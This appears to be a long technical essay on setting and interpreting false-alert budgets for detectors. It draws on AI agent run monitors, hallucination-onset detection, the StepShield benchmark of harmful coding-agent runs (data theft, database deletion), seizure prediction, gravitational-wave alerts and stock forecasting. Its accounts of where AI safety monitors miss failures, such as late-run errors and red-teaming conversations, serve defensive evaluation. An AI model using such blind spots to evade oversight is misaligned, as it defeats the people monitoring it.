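A budget of 40% would allow the company about 4,000 false alerts a day. A budget that high makes more sense when the aim is to save computation by abandoning runs that look hopeless. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator could save 16% of the tokens this way, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%.

### Is one fixed threshold enough?

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold with either the split-conformal rule or a stricter rule whose guarantee holds with high probability. This monitor is almost the same as the method that caught only 36% of failures on HotpotQA, but they found it competitive with E-valuator, and faster.

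Their data were MATH problems solved by two language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26%) and two collections of harmful conversations or responses. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the work, gives approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The last two columns show how far the output had got, on average, when the alarm came:

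| Data | Caught by fixed threshold | Caught by E-valuator | Alarm point, fixed threshold | Alarm point, E-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The fixed threshold did as well as E-valuator on three of the four, but much worse on the Red Teaming conversations, in which people try to get harmful replies from a model.

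Its speed there is also misleading, because the alarm points are averaged over only the cases each monitor caught, and a monitor that catches only the obvious cases can look fast. If we count a missed conversation as running to its end, both monitors let through 76% of the average harmful conversation. By the same calculation, the fixed threshold is still slightly faster on the MATH problems, at 48% versus 52% for Mistral-7B and 55% versus 61% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

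The two studies agree about the threshold of 1/α. Schirmer and colleagues also ran a version of E-valuator that uses this threshold with estimated ratios, and its false-alarm rate exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B's solutions.

Differences between the verifiers probably explain much of the disagreement about the fixed threshold. Both studies used MATH, but Schirmer and colleagues used a different verifier, and their monitors caught more than 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions at a limit of about 30%. Sadhuka and colleagues' verifiers were mediocre, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. A good verifier's latest score already takes the whole text so far into account, so its earlier scores add little. E-valuator did better where the verifier suited the task less well. On HotpotQA, the verifier was a general language model asked to state a probability, and on Red Teaming it was a safety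 classifier that had not been trained to spot harm partway through a conversation.

But the studies also used different models to produce the answers, and one result doesn't fit this explanation. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the MATH verifier with a weaker signal, the probabilities that Mistral-7B gave its own words, detection fell to around 50% at a limit of about 30%. Detection fell for all the monitors, including both versions of E-valuator, because past scores don't help if they contain too little information.

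For the company, the amount of data matters more than this comparison. A fixed threshold needs only clean runs, but E-valuator also needs bad runs, preferably of every length, to estimate how the scores of clean and bad runs differ. A few hundred calibration runs were enough in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests, where failures were common. At the company, a few hundred runs would probably contain no bad ones. Collecting 300 bad runs would take a month, and E-valuator would use only half of them to estimate its ratios.

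*Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids that split by learning and setting its threshold on the same runs, while still limiting false alerts and misses. On a coding agent, it saved 34% of the tokens at a false-positive rate of 13.6%. That rate is again far too high for the company. The company should start with a fixed threshold on each run's highest score. Once it has enough bad runs, it can check whether E-valuator catches more of them at the same false-alert rate.

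### When the unit is a whole traffic stream

The unit can also be much larger than one agent's run. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tests detectors for groups of automated clients that explore a web service together. Each client sends only three valid requests, so none looks suspicious alone. The detectors therefore judge a whole traffic stream, which is all the requests that 10 to 10,000 simulated clients send in one trial.

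The detectors score each stream in windows of up to 64 requests. To set the thresholds, Tavakkoli and colleagues took the highest score from each of 299 harmless streams. With a budget of 1%, the rank rule sets the threshold at the 297th lowest of these scores, which leaves two streams above it. Each of the six detectors in their main comparison then raised a false alarm on at most 2 of 160 harmless test streams, or 1.25%. The most sensitive of the six caught 36% of attacks.

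According to the paper, the 1% false-positive rate applies to one decision per complete stream, and only if new streams resemble the calibration streams and last about as long. The paper doesn't claim that rate in real use for every number of clients. A stream from 10 clients contains 30 requests, which fill two windows, while a stream from 10,000 clients fills about 470. The larger stream has over 200 times as many chances to set off a false alarm. If the four tested sizes were equally common, an overall rate of 1% could mean 4% for the largest streams and zero for the others.

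The test data can't rule that out. One detector raised no false alarms on the 40 harmless streams with 10,000 clients, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 7%.

Tavakkoli and colleagues also decided where each stream began and ended. Traffic to a real web service doesn't stop, so its operator would have to cut it into pieces or count false alarms per hour or per day instead.

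## What does a rate per unit of time mean?

A false-alert rate per run doesn't work for a process without an end, such as a web service or a chemical plant. Suppose a detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alert. The chance of at least one false alert is 94% after a day and practically 100% after a week. A stricter threshold only delays the first false alert. If ordinary fluctuations can cross a fixed threshold, and new decisions keep giving them fresh chances to do so, they will eventually cross it.

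People who monitor such processes therefore limit how often false alerts come, for example to one a day.

### Average run length

The average run length is the mean time, or number of decisions, until a detector raises a false alert. A detector that alerts falsely on 0.1% of its decisions has an average run length of 1,000 decisions, which is 8 hours and 20 minutes at one decision every 30 seconds. If the detector resets after each alert, its false-alert rate is one divided by its average run length.

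To get from a rate to the chance of a false alert in a given time, write λ for the number of false alerts per hour and t for the number of hours. Cut the time into n short slices, each with a probability λt/n of a false alert. The chance that all n slices are silent is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices get shorter. So

P(at least one false alert in time t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

If the false-alert rate stays constant and an alert in one slice of time doesn't change the chance of an alert in another, a detector with an average run length of one month has a 63% chance of raising a false alert within a month. Half of its false alerts come within 21 days of the previous one.

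Suppose the company's detector raises one false alert per run-hour. The clean runs total 1,665 hours a day, so the company gets about 1,665 false alerts a day. Each run lasts a sixth of an hour, so the share of clean runs with at least one false alert is 1 − e^(−1/6), or 15%. That is about 1,530 runs, some of which set off more than one alert.

A run-hour is one hour of one run. About 69 clean runs are in progress at any moment, so one false alert per run-hour means about 69 per hour on the clock. A reviewer who reads the rate as "one false alert per hour" will expect 24 a day but get about 1,650.

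To flag only 1% of clean runs, the company needs a rate of 0.06 per run-hour, or about one false alert every 17 run-hours. It can check this rate with clean data alone. If the true rate is λ, the chance of no false alerts in time t is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. About 50 run-hours (300 runs) without a false alert would therefore show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough. The binomial rule requires almost the same number of runs, 299, for a 1% budget.

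As with rates per step, the conversion fails when false alerts cluster. If the 1,665 alerts came in bursts of five, each within a single run, only about 3% of clean runs would have any false alerts. The company could merge each burst into one alert.

A detector can also have a long average run length even if it often alerts early. Imagine a detector that alerts at the first step in 10% of clean runs and otherwise runs for 5,555 steps before alerting. It flags 10% of the company's 50-step runs, although its average run length of about 5,000 steps would imply 1%.

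### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A detector that judges each step separately has to choose between alerting on one odd step and missing a long series of slightly odd ones. The statistician E. S. Page published a way round this in 1954, now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. After each step it adds a number x that is positive on average once something has gone wrong and negative on average before that. If the total falls below zero, CUSUM sets it back to zero:

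S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t).

The detector alerts when S reaches a threshold h.

The best choice for x is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The verifier in the last section marked 40% of the steps in bad runs and 10% of those in clean runs as worrying. A worrying step then adds ln 4, or 1.39, and any other step adds ln(2/3), or −0.41. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can use 3 and −1, which are nearly in the same proportion. In this example, the agent goes wrong at step 7 and the threshold is 6:

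| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying? | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| x | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Step 2 is worrying, but the steps after it cancel out its effect. The three worrying steps between steps 7 and 10 are close enough together to set off an alert, which comes on the fourth step after the agent went wrong.

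Without the reset to zero, the total would fall by an average of 0.6 per clean step. After 1,000 clean steps it would be around −600, and since it rises by an average of 0.6 per bad step, it would need about 1,000 bad steps to get back to zero. Similarly, the gambler who bets that a run is bad has almost no money left after a long clean stretch. CUSUM in effect tops the gambler up to $1 whenever the money falls below that, but Ville's inequality then no longer applies. With endless top-ups, the gambler will eventually get lucky, so every CUSUM with a fixed threshold raises a false alert at some point.

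A higher threshold makes false alerts rarer but real alerts later. If steps are independent, the exact averages for this example, starting from a total of zero, are:

| Threshold | Average run length | Average steps to detect a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92 steps | 7.5 |
| 9 | 515 steps | 12.5 |
| 12 | 2,505 steps | 17.5 |

Raising the threshold by 3 multiplies the average run length by about five but adds only five steps of delay. To flag 1% of its clean runs, the company needs an average run length of about 5,000 steps, which requires a threshold of 14. At that threshold, the detector takes about 21 steps to detect that a run has gone wrong, which would be too slow for many 50-step runs.

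Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can do much better when the average run length is large. If γ is the average run length and D is the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the change, the shortest possible delay is approximately

ln γ / D.

In the example, D is 0.31, so a fivefold increase in γ adds at least ln 5 / 0.31, or about five steps, to the delay. The formula is less reliable for the total delay when γ is small. For an average run length of 515 steps, it gives a delay of 20 steps, but the delay for the CUSUM in the table is only 12.5.

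### A threshold that rises over time

A detector can limit the chance of ever raising a false alert on an endless stream only if it gets stricter over time. Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *gridcp*, a software package for spotting changes in data streams. They simulated 20,000 streams of 100 random numbers with no change in them and set the threshold so that 5% of the streams would raise a false alert. Then they ran the detector on 100,000 new streams, each 10,000 numbers long.

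With a constant false-alarm rate, 5% over 100 observations would grow to 99.4% over 10,000. Moen and colleagues report that the rate instead stayed close to 5%, and show this in a graph without giving a final figure. The reason is that their detector compares its score with the threshold multiplied by a penalty. They recommend

log t + √(log t),

where t is the number of observations so far. This penalty is 6.8 after 100 observations and 12.2 after 10,000, so a change has to produce almost twice as strong a score to set off an alarm. For a user who expects changes late in the stream, that is a real cost.

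The package can also calibrate to an average run length, without the penalty. It simulates clean streams whose length equals the desired average run length and picks the threshold at which 37% of them (1/e) raise no alarm. This method relies on the exponential formula above. When Moen and colleagues checked it on 100,000 streams for each target, the waiting times visibly departed from the formula for a target of 10 observations, but not for 100 or 1,000. The average run lengths were close to all three targets.

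Another simulation compared the two kinds of calibration on streams of 1,000 observations. The detector with an average run length of 1,000 found changes sooner than the one with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This is expected, because the first detector's calibration allows a false alarm in about 63% of clean streams of that length. Anyone comparing detectors should convert both targets to the same unit first.

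Successive observations in real data are rarely independent, so the package can also build its clean streams by joining random blocks of real event-free data, which preserves the dependence within each block. The default block length is the cube root of the number of observations. For a year of readings taken every minute, that is about 80 minutes, too short to preserve a daily cycle. If the sensors behave differently at night, a user should choose longer blocks.

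### Run length in tokens

The unit can be something other than clock time. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures average run length in tokens. The aim was to raise an alarm as soon as a language model begins a hallucination, a passage it makes up, while it is still writing. The test data were 2,700 model outputs in which people had marked any hallucinations, and 1,757 of them had none. The outputs averaged about 120 tokens.

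Itkin joined the clean outputs into one long text and counted the false alarms in it. Measuring each output separately would have cut off every run length at the end of the output, making it impossible to observe an average of 200 tokens in most of them.

These are the average delays in tokens for the hallucinations that each detector caught, with the share caught in brackets:

| Detector | Run length 50 | Run length 100 | Run length 200 |
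|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, each token alone | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear score, each token alone | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |

The network with CUSUM was the fastest, but most of its advantage over the linear detector came from a better score for each token. At a run length of 100, switching from a linear to a nonlinear score cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the nonlinear score cut it by another 4.5. The network's use of earlier context cut it by a further 1.9 tokens, but that difference could be due to chance.

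Strangely, the network caught more hallucinations when Itkin allowed fewer false alarms. This is probably because, at the looser settings, it often raised an alarm before the hallucination began and had no second chance to catch it.

The delays also look better than they are because they leave out the hallucinations each detector missed. Counting a miss as a delay until the end of the output raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens at a run length of 100. Lorden's formula gives 1.3 tokens for the same data. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the network's score, which captures less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements it receives. Rescaling the score or adding more measurements didn't help.

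Itkin describes an average run length of 100 tokens as a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is a rate per token. By the exponential formula, 70% of clean 120-token outputs would contain at least one false alarm. The share could be lower in practice because scores for neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated. A 1% rate per output would need an average run length of about 12,000 tokens. Itkin points out this difference and chooses the rate per token because Lorden's formula uses it. This choice is reasonable for comparing detectors with the theory, but readers would not consider the false-alarm rate low if they saw warnings on most correct answers.

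### A CUSUM with a budget per run

An agent's run ends, so a CUSUM for agents can have a false-alert budget per run instead of per unit of time. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor that learns only from healthy runs. It tracks what the agent wrote, how uncertain the model was about its words, and which actions the agent took. For each of these, a small network predicts the next step from the previous ones, and a CUSUM adds up how far off the predictions are. The monitor's score is the highest of the three totals.

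Dubey calibrated the threshold on the highest score from each healthy validation run, using a 5% false-alert budget and the plain quantile instead of the stricter rank rule.

On simulated runs, the monitor caught 71% of failures, an average of 4.6 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on 4.4% of healthy runs. On one set of real runs, it caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. Small calibration sets may partly explain the higher false-alarm rate. Dubey treats 15 healthy runs as enough, but the rank rule needs at least 19 to keep the false-alarm rate to 5% even on average.

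The monitor did much worse on AFTraj-2K, the collection of runs Zhang and colleagues published with AgentForesight. Its AUC there was 0.745, but at the 5% budget it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random. CUSUM's built-in delay explains much of this. In 61% of the failed runs, the agent went wrong within three steps of the end, and the monitor caught none of those. In the only 7% of failed runs where at least nine steps remained, it caught 51%, compared with 17% for a simpler detector that scores each step separately.

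A CUSUM is therefore most useful when failures develop slowly. The company's runs have 50 steps, so it would help to know how many steps usually pass between an agent's first mistake and the end of the run.

Dubey also tried a simple check that recalculates an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned. On the same real runs, it caught 60% of failures with no false positives among the 63 healthy runs. That result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 4.6%, but a check like this has no threshold to set and can't accumulate chance evidence over time.

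### How often the detector decides

A rate per decision becomes a rate per day only once we know how many decisions the detector makes:

false alerts per day = false-alert rate per decision × event-free decisions per day.

Blakely used this to choose the 0.1% limit for the plant before seeing any results. At one decision every 30 seconds, a detector makes 2,880 decisions a day, so 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29. The simulator originally produced a reading every second. At that pace, 0.1% would have meant 86 false alarms a day, although many would probably have come in bursts.

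The 11 detectors did not all produce scores equally often. One of the neural networks scored windows of readings instead of single ones, and produced about one score for every 20 from the other detectors. At the limit of 0.1% per decision, it would raise a false alarm only about once a week. An operator who could handle three a day could run this network at 2% per decision, where it would catch more events. Blakely acknowledges that the limit fixes the false-alarm rate per decision and not the number of interruptions. The comparison was therefore harder on this network than it would have been under a limit of three false alarms a day.

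The company's detector makes 300 decisions per run-hour. If a new model completed the same 50 steps in 5 minutes instead of 10, the detector would make 600, and the false-alert rate per run-hour would double. But the clean runs would take half as many hours, so the number of false alerts a day wouldn't change. For processes that can speed up or slow down, a rate per run or per step is easier to interpret than a rate per hour of running time.

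The speed of the process also affects how strict a time-based budget is. In *PROVIA*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that watches video from a camera worn by someone cooking or assembling something and warns them of mistakes. They set budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 false alarm per minute of correct work, excluding time spent on mistaken steps. They chose thresholds on validation videos and kept them fixed for the test.

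| | Cooking videos | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per minute | about 1 | about 19 |
| Mistakes caught at 0.1 per minute | 15% | 3% |
| Mistakes caught at 0.5 per minute | 60% | 12% |
| Mistakes caught at 1 per minute | 84% | 21% |
| False alarms per minute on test videos, 0.1 budget | 0.075 | 0.093 |

The system makes a decision each time it predicts that a step has ended. People in the cooking videos complete about one step a minute, so a limit of one false alarm per minute allows one after almost every correct step. At that limit, a rule that only counted steps, without using the video, caught 83% of mistakes, almost the same as PROVIA's 84%. For the mixed tasks, the same limit allows a false alarm after only about 5% of correct steps, and the step-counting rule caught 8% of mistakes. Wen and colleagues ran such rules as controls and count a system as detecting mistakes only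 where it beats all of them, which is a good safeguard against setting the limit too high.

On a third set of videos, PROVIA exceeded the budget of 0.1 false alarms per minute, raising 0.126. It caught 10% of mistakes, fewer than the rules that didn't use the video. The validation videos for that set contained only four mistakes, so Wen and colleagues had little data for picking the threshold that caught the most mistakes within the budget.

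PROVIA adds up evidence with a relative of CUSUM called the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. After each step, it calculates

S_t = (1 + S_(t−1)) × ξ_t,

where ξ_t is the ratio of the evidence for a mistake to the evidence against one. In gambling terms, the gambler receives a new dollar before every step and bets everything. If the ratios are exact likelihood ratios, the bets are fair in a clean stream, so the expected money after t steps is t dollars. When the gambler reaches the threshold A and the detector alerts, the average number of dollars received equals the average amount of money held, which is at least A. The average run length is therefore at least A steps. A company that wanted 5,000 steps between false alerts could set A to 5,000 without any calibration data, just as a threshold of 1/α limits false alerts per run. PROVIA's ratios are estimates, so Wen and colleagues had to set the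 threshold from data.

### Several searches at once

When several detectors watch the same stream, their false alerts add up. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA observatories look for gravitational waves, ripples in space from events such as the collision of two black holes. They send public alerts so that astronomers can point telescopes at the source. Several programs search the data at once, each with its own false-alarm rate.

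According to LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *Data Analysis*, part of the guide to these alerts, the limits are:

| | Limit for each search | Number of searches assumed | Estimated false alarms overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers, significant alerts | 1 per 6 months | 6 | 1 per month |
| Bursts of any shape, significant alerts | 1 per 3 years | 3 | 1 per year |
| Mergers, low-significance alerts | 2 per day | no correction | up to 10 per day |
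| Bursts of any shape, low-significance alerts | 2 per day | no correction | up to 4 per day |

The number of searches is called the trials factor. Dividing the overall limit by this number is the Bonferroni method, applied to searches instead of steps. The correction is conservative because searches that react to the same noise at the same moment produce one combined candidate instead of several.

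The limit for each search changes when the observatories add or remove a search. The rule, as described in *PyCBC Live search for compact binary mergers* (2026), was always one false alarm per N months, where N is the trials factor. LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *Change Log* (2025) shows that N for mergers was 4 in November 2023. N is now 6, so each search has to be stricter than it was then to keep the total at about one false alarm a month. A company that adds a second detector to the same runs should likewise lower the limit for each detector, or its reviewers will get up to twice as many false alerts.

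The two kinds of alert have such different limits because scientists check every significant alert and confirm or withdraw it, usually within a day. Nobody checks low-significance alerts any further, so a few more add almost no work for the observatories.

These limits date from the observatories' fourth run, and the next is due to start in mid-January 2027, according to the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics' *Astronomy with gravitational waves*. The fourth run lasted from May 2023 to November 2025 and produced roughly 250 candidates in real time, according to the institute's *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration successfully wraps up its fourth Observing Run* (2025). One false merger alarm a month would be about 30 over that period, or roughly one candidate in eight. The real share is probably lower, because the detectors were off for several months and scientists withdrew some alerts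 after checking them.

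## What counts as one false alert when alerts repeat or come early?

Suppose the score in one of the company's clean runs rises above the threshold at step 11 and stays there until step 30. A step takes 12 seconds, so this lasts 4 of the run's 10 minutes. The number of false alerts depends on the counting rule:

| Rule | False alerts | False alerts per run-hour, for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Count every step above the threshold | 20 | 120 |
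| After each alert, stay silent for 5 steps | 4 | 24 |
| Count each rise above the threshold | 1 | 6 |

One could also skip counting and report that the detector spent 40% of the run in a state of warning.

A brief dip in the score can also change the count. If the score falls below the threshold only at step 20, the last rule gives two false alerts instead of one. Many researchers therefore merge alerts that come close together.

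A rate per trajectory avoids most of this, because a run is flagged once however many alerts it produces. With a rate per hour, choosing the rule for counting repeats after seeing the results can cut the false-alert rate by a factor of 20 without changing the detector. The same rule also has to apply to correct alerts. If a bad run and a clean run each produce 20 alerts in a row, precision is 50%, but merging only the false alerts into one would raise it to 95%.

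### Matching alerts with events

Researchers who predict epileptic seizures have worked on these rules for over 20 years. They usually set two intervals in advance. The seizure prediction horizon is the minimum time between an alarm and the seizure, so that the patient can take medication or get somewhere safe. The seizure occurrence period comes next, and the alarm is correct only if the seizure begins during it.

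The lengths vary a lot. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network*, set a minimum of 30 minutes and a window of 20. *An effective fusion model for seizure prediction* uses 5 and 30. Costa, Teixeira and Pinto (2024), in *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning*, set a minimum of 10 minutes and chose a window of 20 to 50 minutes for each patient from the training data. Alotaiby, Alshebeili and colleagues (2017), in *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals*, had no minimum and accepted seizures up to two hours after the alarm in their longest setting. (Confusingly, they call this whole window the "prediction horizon".)

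For an alarm at noon, the rules work out as follows:

| Rule | The seizure must begin between |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 12:30 and 12:50 |
| *An effective fusion model* | 12:05 and 12:35 |
| Costa and colleagues | 12:10 and 12:30 to 13:00, depending on the patient |
| Alotaiby and colleagues | 12:00 and 14:00 |

If the seizure begins at 12:20, the alarm is false under Wu and colleagues' rule and correct under the other three. Their rule also counts the seizure as missed, so one alarm that comes slightly too late raises the counts of both false alarms and missed seizures. That is fair if patients need 30 minutes' warning, but a shorter warning would still help a patient who only needs to get out of a swimming pool.

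There is no agreed length for the window. *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance of neural network-based seizure prediction* reports that earlier work found 30 to 60 minutes to be best. A longer window makes every detector look better. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* points out that with a long enough window and frequent enough seizures, any algorithm's detection rate can approach 100%. For example, if a hospital patient has 3.6 seizures a day at random times and the window is 24 hours, an alarm at noon every day would "predict" every seizure, and 97% of the alarms would be correct.

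The events themselves also need a counting rule. Seizures often come in clusters, and many studies count only lead seizures, which follow a long enough seizure-free interval. Wu and colleagues required one hour, and Costa and colleagues required 4.5 hours. *Online Prediction of Lead Seizures from iEEG Data* warns that a shorter interval usually improves the results because it includes follow-up seizures, which are much easier to predict.

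### Silent periods

Many systems raise no new alarm for some time after the last one. A detector can't raise a false alarm while it is silent, so Costa and colleagues leave that time out of the denominator:

false alarms per hour = false alarms / (event-free hours − false alarms × length of the silent period).

Suppose a detector with a silent period of one hour raises 8 false alarms in 24 event-free hours. The formula gives 8 / (24 − 8), or 0.5 per hour. Dividing by all 24 hours would give 0.33 per hour.

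The difference grows with the number of alarms. A detector whose score is always above the threshold would raise a new alarm as soon as each silent period ended, or 24 a day. Plain division gives it a rate of one per hour, the highest possible with this silent period. The formula describes this constant warning better, because its denominator falls to zero and the rate grows without limit.

Keeping a detector silent after each alarm can also suppress correct alarms. Costa and colleagues tested the same classifiers on 104 seizures in 40 patients under two rules. Under the first, the system raised an alarm when its smoothed score passed 0.7, then stayed silent for 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the patient. Under the second, it displayed "high risk" whenever the score was above 0.7, and a seizure counted as forecast if the display appeared at any point in the right window. With logistic regression,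 a simple statistical classifier, the average detection rate was 13% under the first rule and 28% under the second.

The scores and the threshold were the same, so the extra detections must come mainly from seizures where the alarm had gone off too early and the system was then silent when an alarm would have counted. This is a good reason to check how many events fall inside a silent period when using one.

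### Time in warning

Time in warning is the share of the monitored time that a patient or operator spends under an active warning. It can give the opposite impression from a count of alerts. Here are two invented detectors on an event-free day, each silent while its warning lasts:

| | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 2 | 10 |
| Length of each warning | 10 hours | 10 minutes |
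| False alerts per hour | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| False alerts per hour, silent time removed | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Time in warning | 83% | 7% |

Detector E easily meets the limit of 0.15 false alerts per hour that many seizure researchers use, if they divide the number of false alerts by the whole day. But a patient who acted on every alert could hardly ever drive or swim. Leaving the silent time out of the calculation puts E slightly behind F, but still doesn't show how large the difference between them is.

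The same problem appears in Alotaiby and colleagues' results from real data. They measured "false waiting time", which runs from a false alarm to the end of its window, and counted repeated alarms within one window as one. In their illustration, false waiting takes up 2 of 4 normal hours, so the specificity is 50%. With the two-hour window, their method predicted 89% of seizures with 0.39 false alarms per hour, but its specificity was only 37%, meaning a patient would have spent 63% of normal time waiting for a seizure that didn't come.

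### What would random warnings achieve?

A detector that gives warnings at random times catches some events by luck. If it spends a share ρ of the time in warning, each event has a probability ρ of falling inside a warning. Gadhoumi and colleagues therefore compare a method's detection rate with its time in warning. The probability that random warnings catch at least n of N events is

P = Σ C(N, k) ρ^k (1 − ρ)^(N−k), summed over k from n to N.

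Suppose a method predicts 8 of 10 seizures. If it spends 25% of the time in warning, it has a 0.04% chance of doing this well by luck. If it spends 63% of the time in warning, that chance is 22%, so the result is hardly evidence of skill.

The random detector has to spend as much time in warning as the real one. Alotaiby and colleagues compared their method with random predictors whose alarms came as far apart, on average, as the patient's seizures. For one patient, that meant an alarm every 39.5 hours. Their own method raised a false alarm about every 2.6 hours on average, so it had many more chances to be lucky. *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* avoids this by working out the random alarm rate from the time in warning. The paper's formula follows from the fact that a moment is free of warning only if no alarm came within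 the length w of one warning before it:

random alarms per hour = −ln(1 − ρ) / w.

For 63% of the time in two-hour warnings, this gives one random alarm about every two hours.

Wu and colleagues instead compare their method with a random predictor that has the same false-alarm rate. They put that rate and the length of the window into the exponential formula from the last section. At their average of 0.29 false alarms per hour and a 20-minute window, a random predictor would catch 9% of seizures, while their method caught 92%. They report p-values below 5% for 10 of 13 patients, but these don't seem to come from the formula. For a patient with all three seizures predicted and 0.5 false alarms per hour, the formula gives a p-value of 0.4%, but the paper reports 6.3%.

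The share of time a detector spends in warning can also understate how often it would succeed by chance. Suppose a detector gives a 10-minute warning every 100 minutes, so it is in warning 10% of the time. If any warning in the half hour before a seizure counts as a success, it will succeed 40% of the time by chance. Costa and colleagues' "high risk" rule works like this, so their detection rate of 28% shouldn't be compared directly with the 13% of the time that the system spent at high risk. They instead moved each seizure to a random point in the event-free recording, scored the same warnings again, and repeated this 30 times. The "high risk" rule beat the average of these shuffled results in 15 of 40 patients, and the alarm rule did so in 5. Shuffling is generally the safest method because it applies the same matching rule to the random comparison.

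A single score can include the comparison. Yang, Truong and colleagues (2022), in *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting*, count all false alarms within the same hour as one, so a day can contain at most 24. Their score is

½ × (detection rate − false alarms per day / 24 + 1).

A detector that never alerts scores 0.5, and so does one that alerts all the time.

### Merged alerts in the stock market

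*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, September 2026) applied a preset false-alert budget to 350 US stocks. The event was the start of an episode in which a standard statistical test flags a stock's price as accelerating too fast for a random walk. The flag can switch on and off repeatedly, so Singh also merged flagged stretches at most two days apart into one episode and required each episode to last at least five days.

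The detector tried to forecast these episodes up to ten trading days ahead. Singh merged alerts for the same stock within five days into one cluster, and called a cluster false if no episode began in the following ten days. The denominator was the number of days on which the stock was not already in an episode, divided by 252, the number of trading days in a year. Singh set thresholds on validation data for budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 false clusters per stock per year and left them unchanged for the test. The balanced model learned from a small sample in which days before an episode were much more common than in the full data:

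| Budget | Balanced model: episodes caught | Balanced model: false clusters | Full-data model: episodes caught | Full-data model: false clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 1.16 |
| 1 | 24.1% | 1.03 | 25.1% | 1.51 |
| 2 | 42.5% | 1.64 | 40.5% | 1.84 |

At the strictest budget, the full-data model raised more than twice as many false clusters as allowed, though it seems to catch more episodes than the balanced model. At 1.16 false clusters a year, linear interpolation between the balanced model's results suggests it would catch about 28% of episodes, nearly twice as many as the full-data model.

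A budget of one or two false clusters a year applies to each stock. At 1.64 false clusters per stock per year, someone watching all 350 stocks would get about 570 a year, or more than two every trading day. Only about 4% of the clusters would be real, because episodes are so rare, roughly one per stock every five or six years.

Merging alerts creates a loophole for a detector that is always on. If it alerted on every stock every day, it would catch every episode, and its false alerts would merge into one cluster between each episode and the next. That would be fewer than 0.2 false clusters per stock per year, well within the strictest budget. Singh's models probably don't benefit much from this. If their warnings had usually lasted for months, most of the episodes they caught would have had the full ten days of lead time, but the balanced model's median was 5.4 to 6.5 days. Still, a budget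 for merged alerts should come with a limit on how much time a detector can spend in warning, or on how long a cluster can last before it counts as another false alert.

### Alerts before the harmful step

A detector can alert at step 5 of an agent's run that doesn't go wrong until step 40. The false-alert rate per trajectory doesn't count this alert, because it covers only runs that never go wrong. The detection rate may count it as a success, even though the detector might have reacted to something harmless.

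*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures when detectors flag harmful behavior by coding agents. It contains 9,429 agent runs, which language models wrote based on 127 patterns of real incidents, such as stealing data or deleting a database. In every bad run, a label marks the first harmful step. Only the detector's first flag counts, and it earns credit only if it comes at that step or up to three steps later. The early intervention rate is the share of flagged bad runs in which the first flag earns credit. The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first harmful step to the first flag, and it is negative if flags tend to come too early.

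They tested four detectors on 108 bad runs and 108 clean ones. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Detector | Bad runs flagged | Flagged in time | Intervention gap | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard (847 text patterns) | 93 | 21 | −5.0 steps | 84 |
| ConstraintGuard (23 kinds of rule) | 26 | 2 | −5.3 steps | 27 |
| HybridGuard (patterns, then a language model) | 82 | 33 | −2.7 steps | 48 |
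| LLMJudge (a language model) | 103 | 92 | −0.4 steps | 6 |

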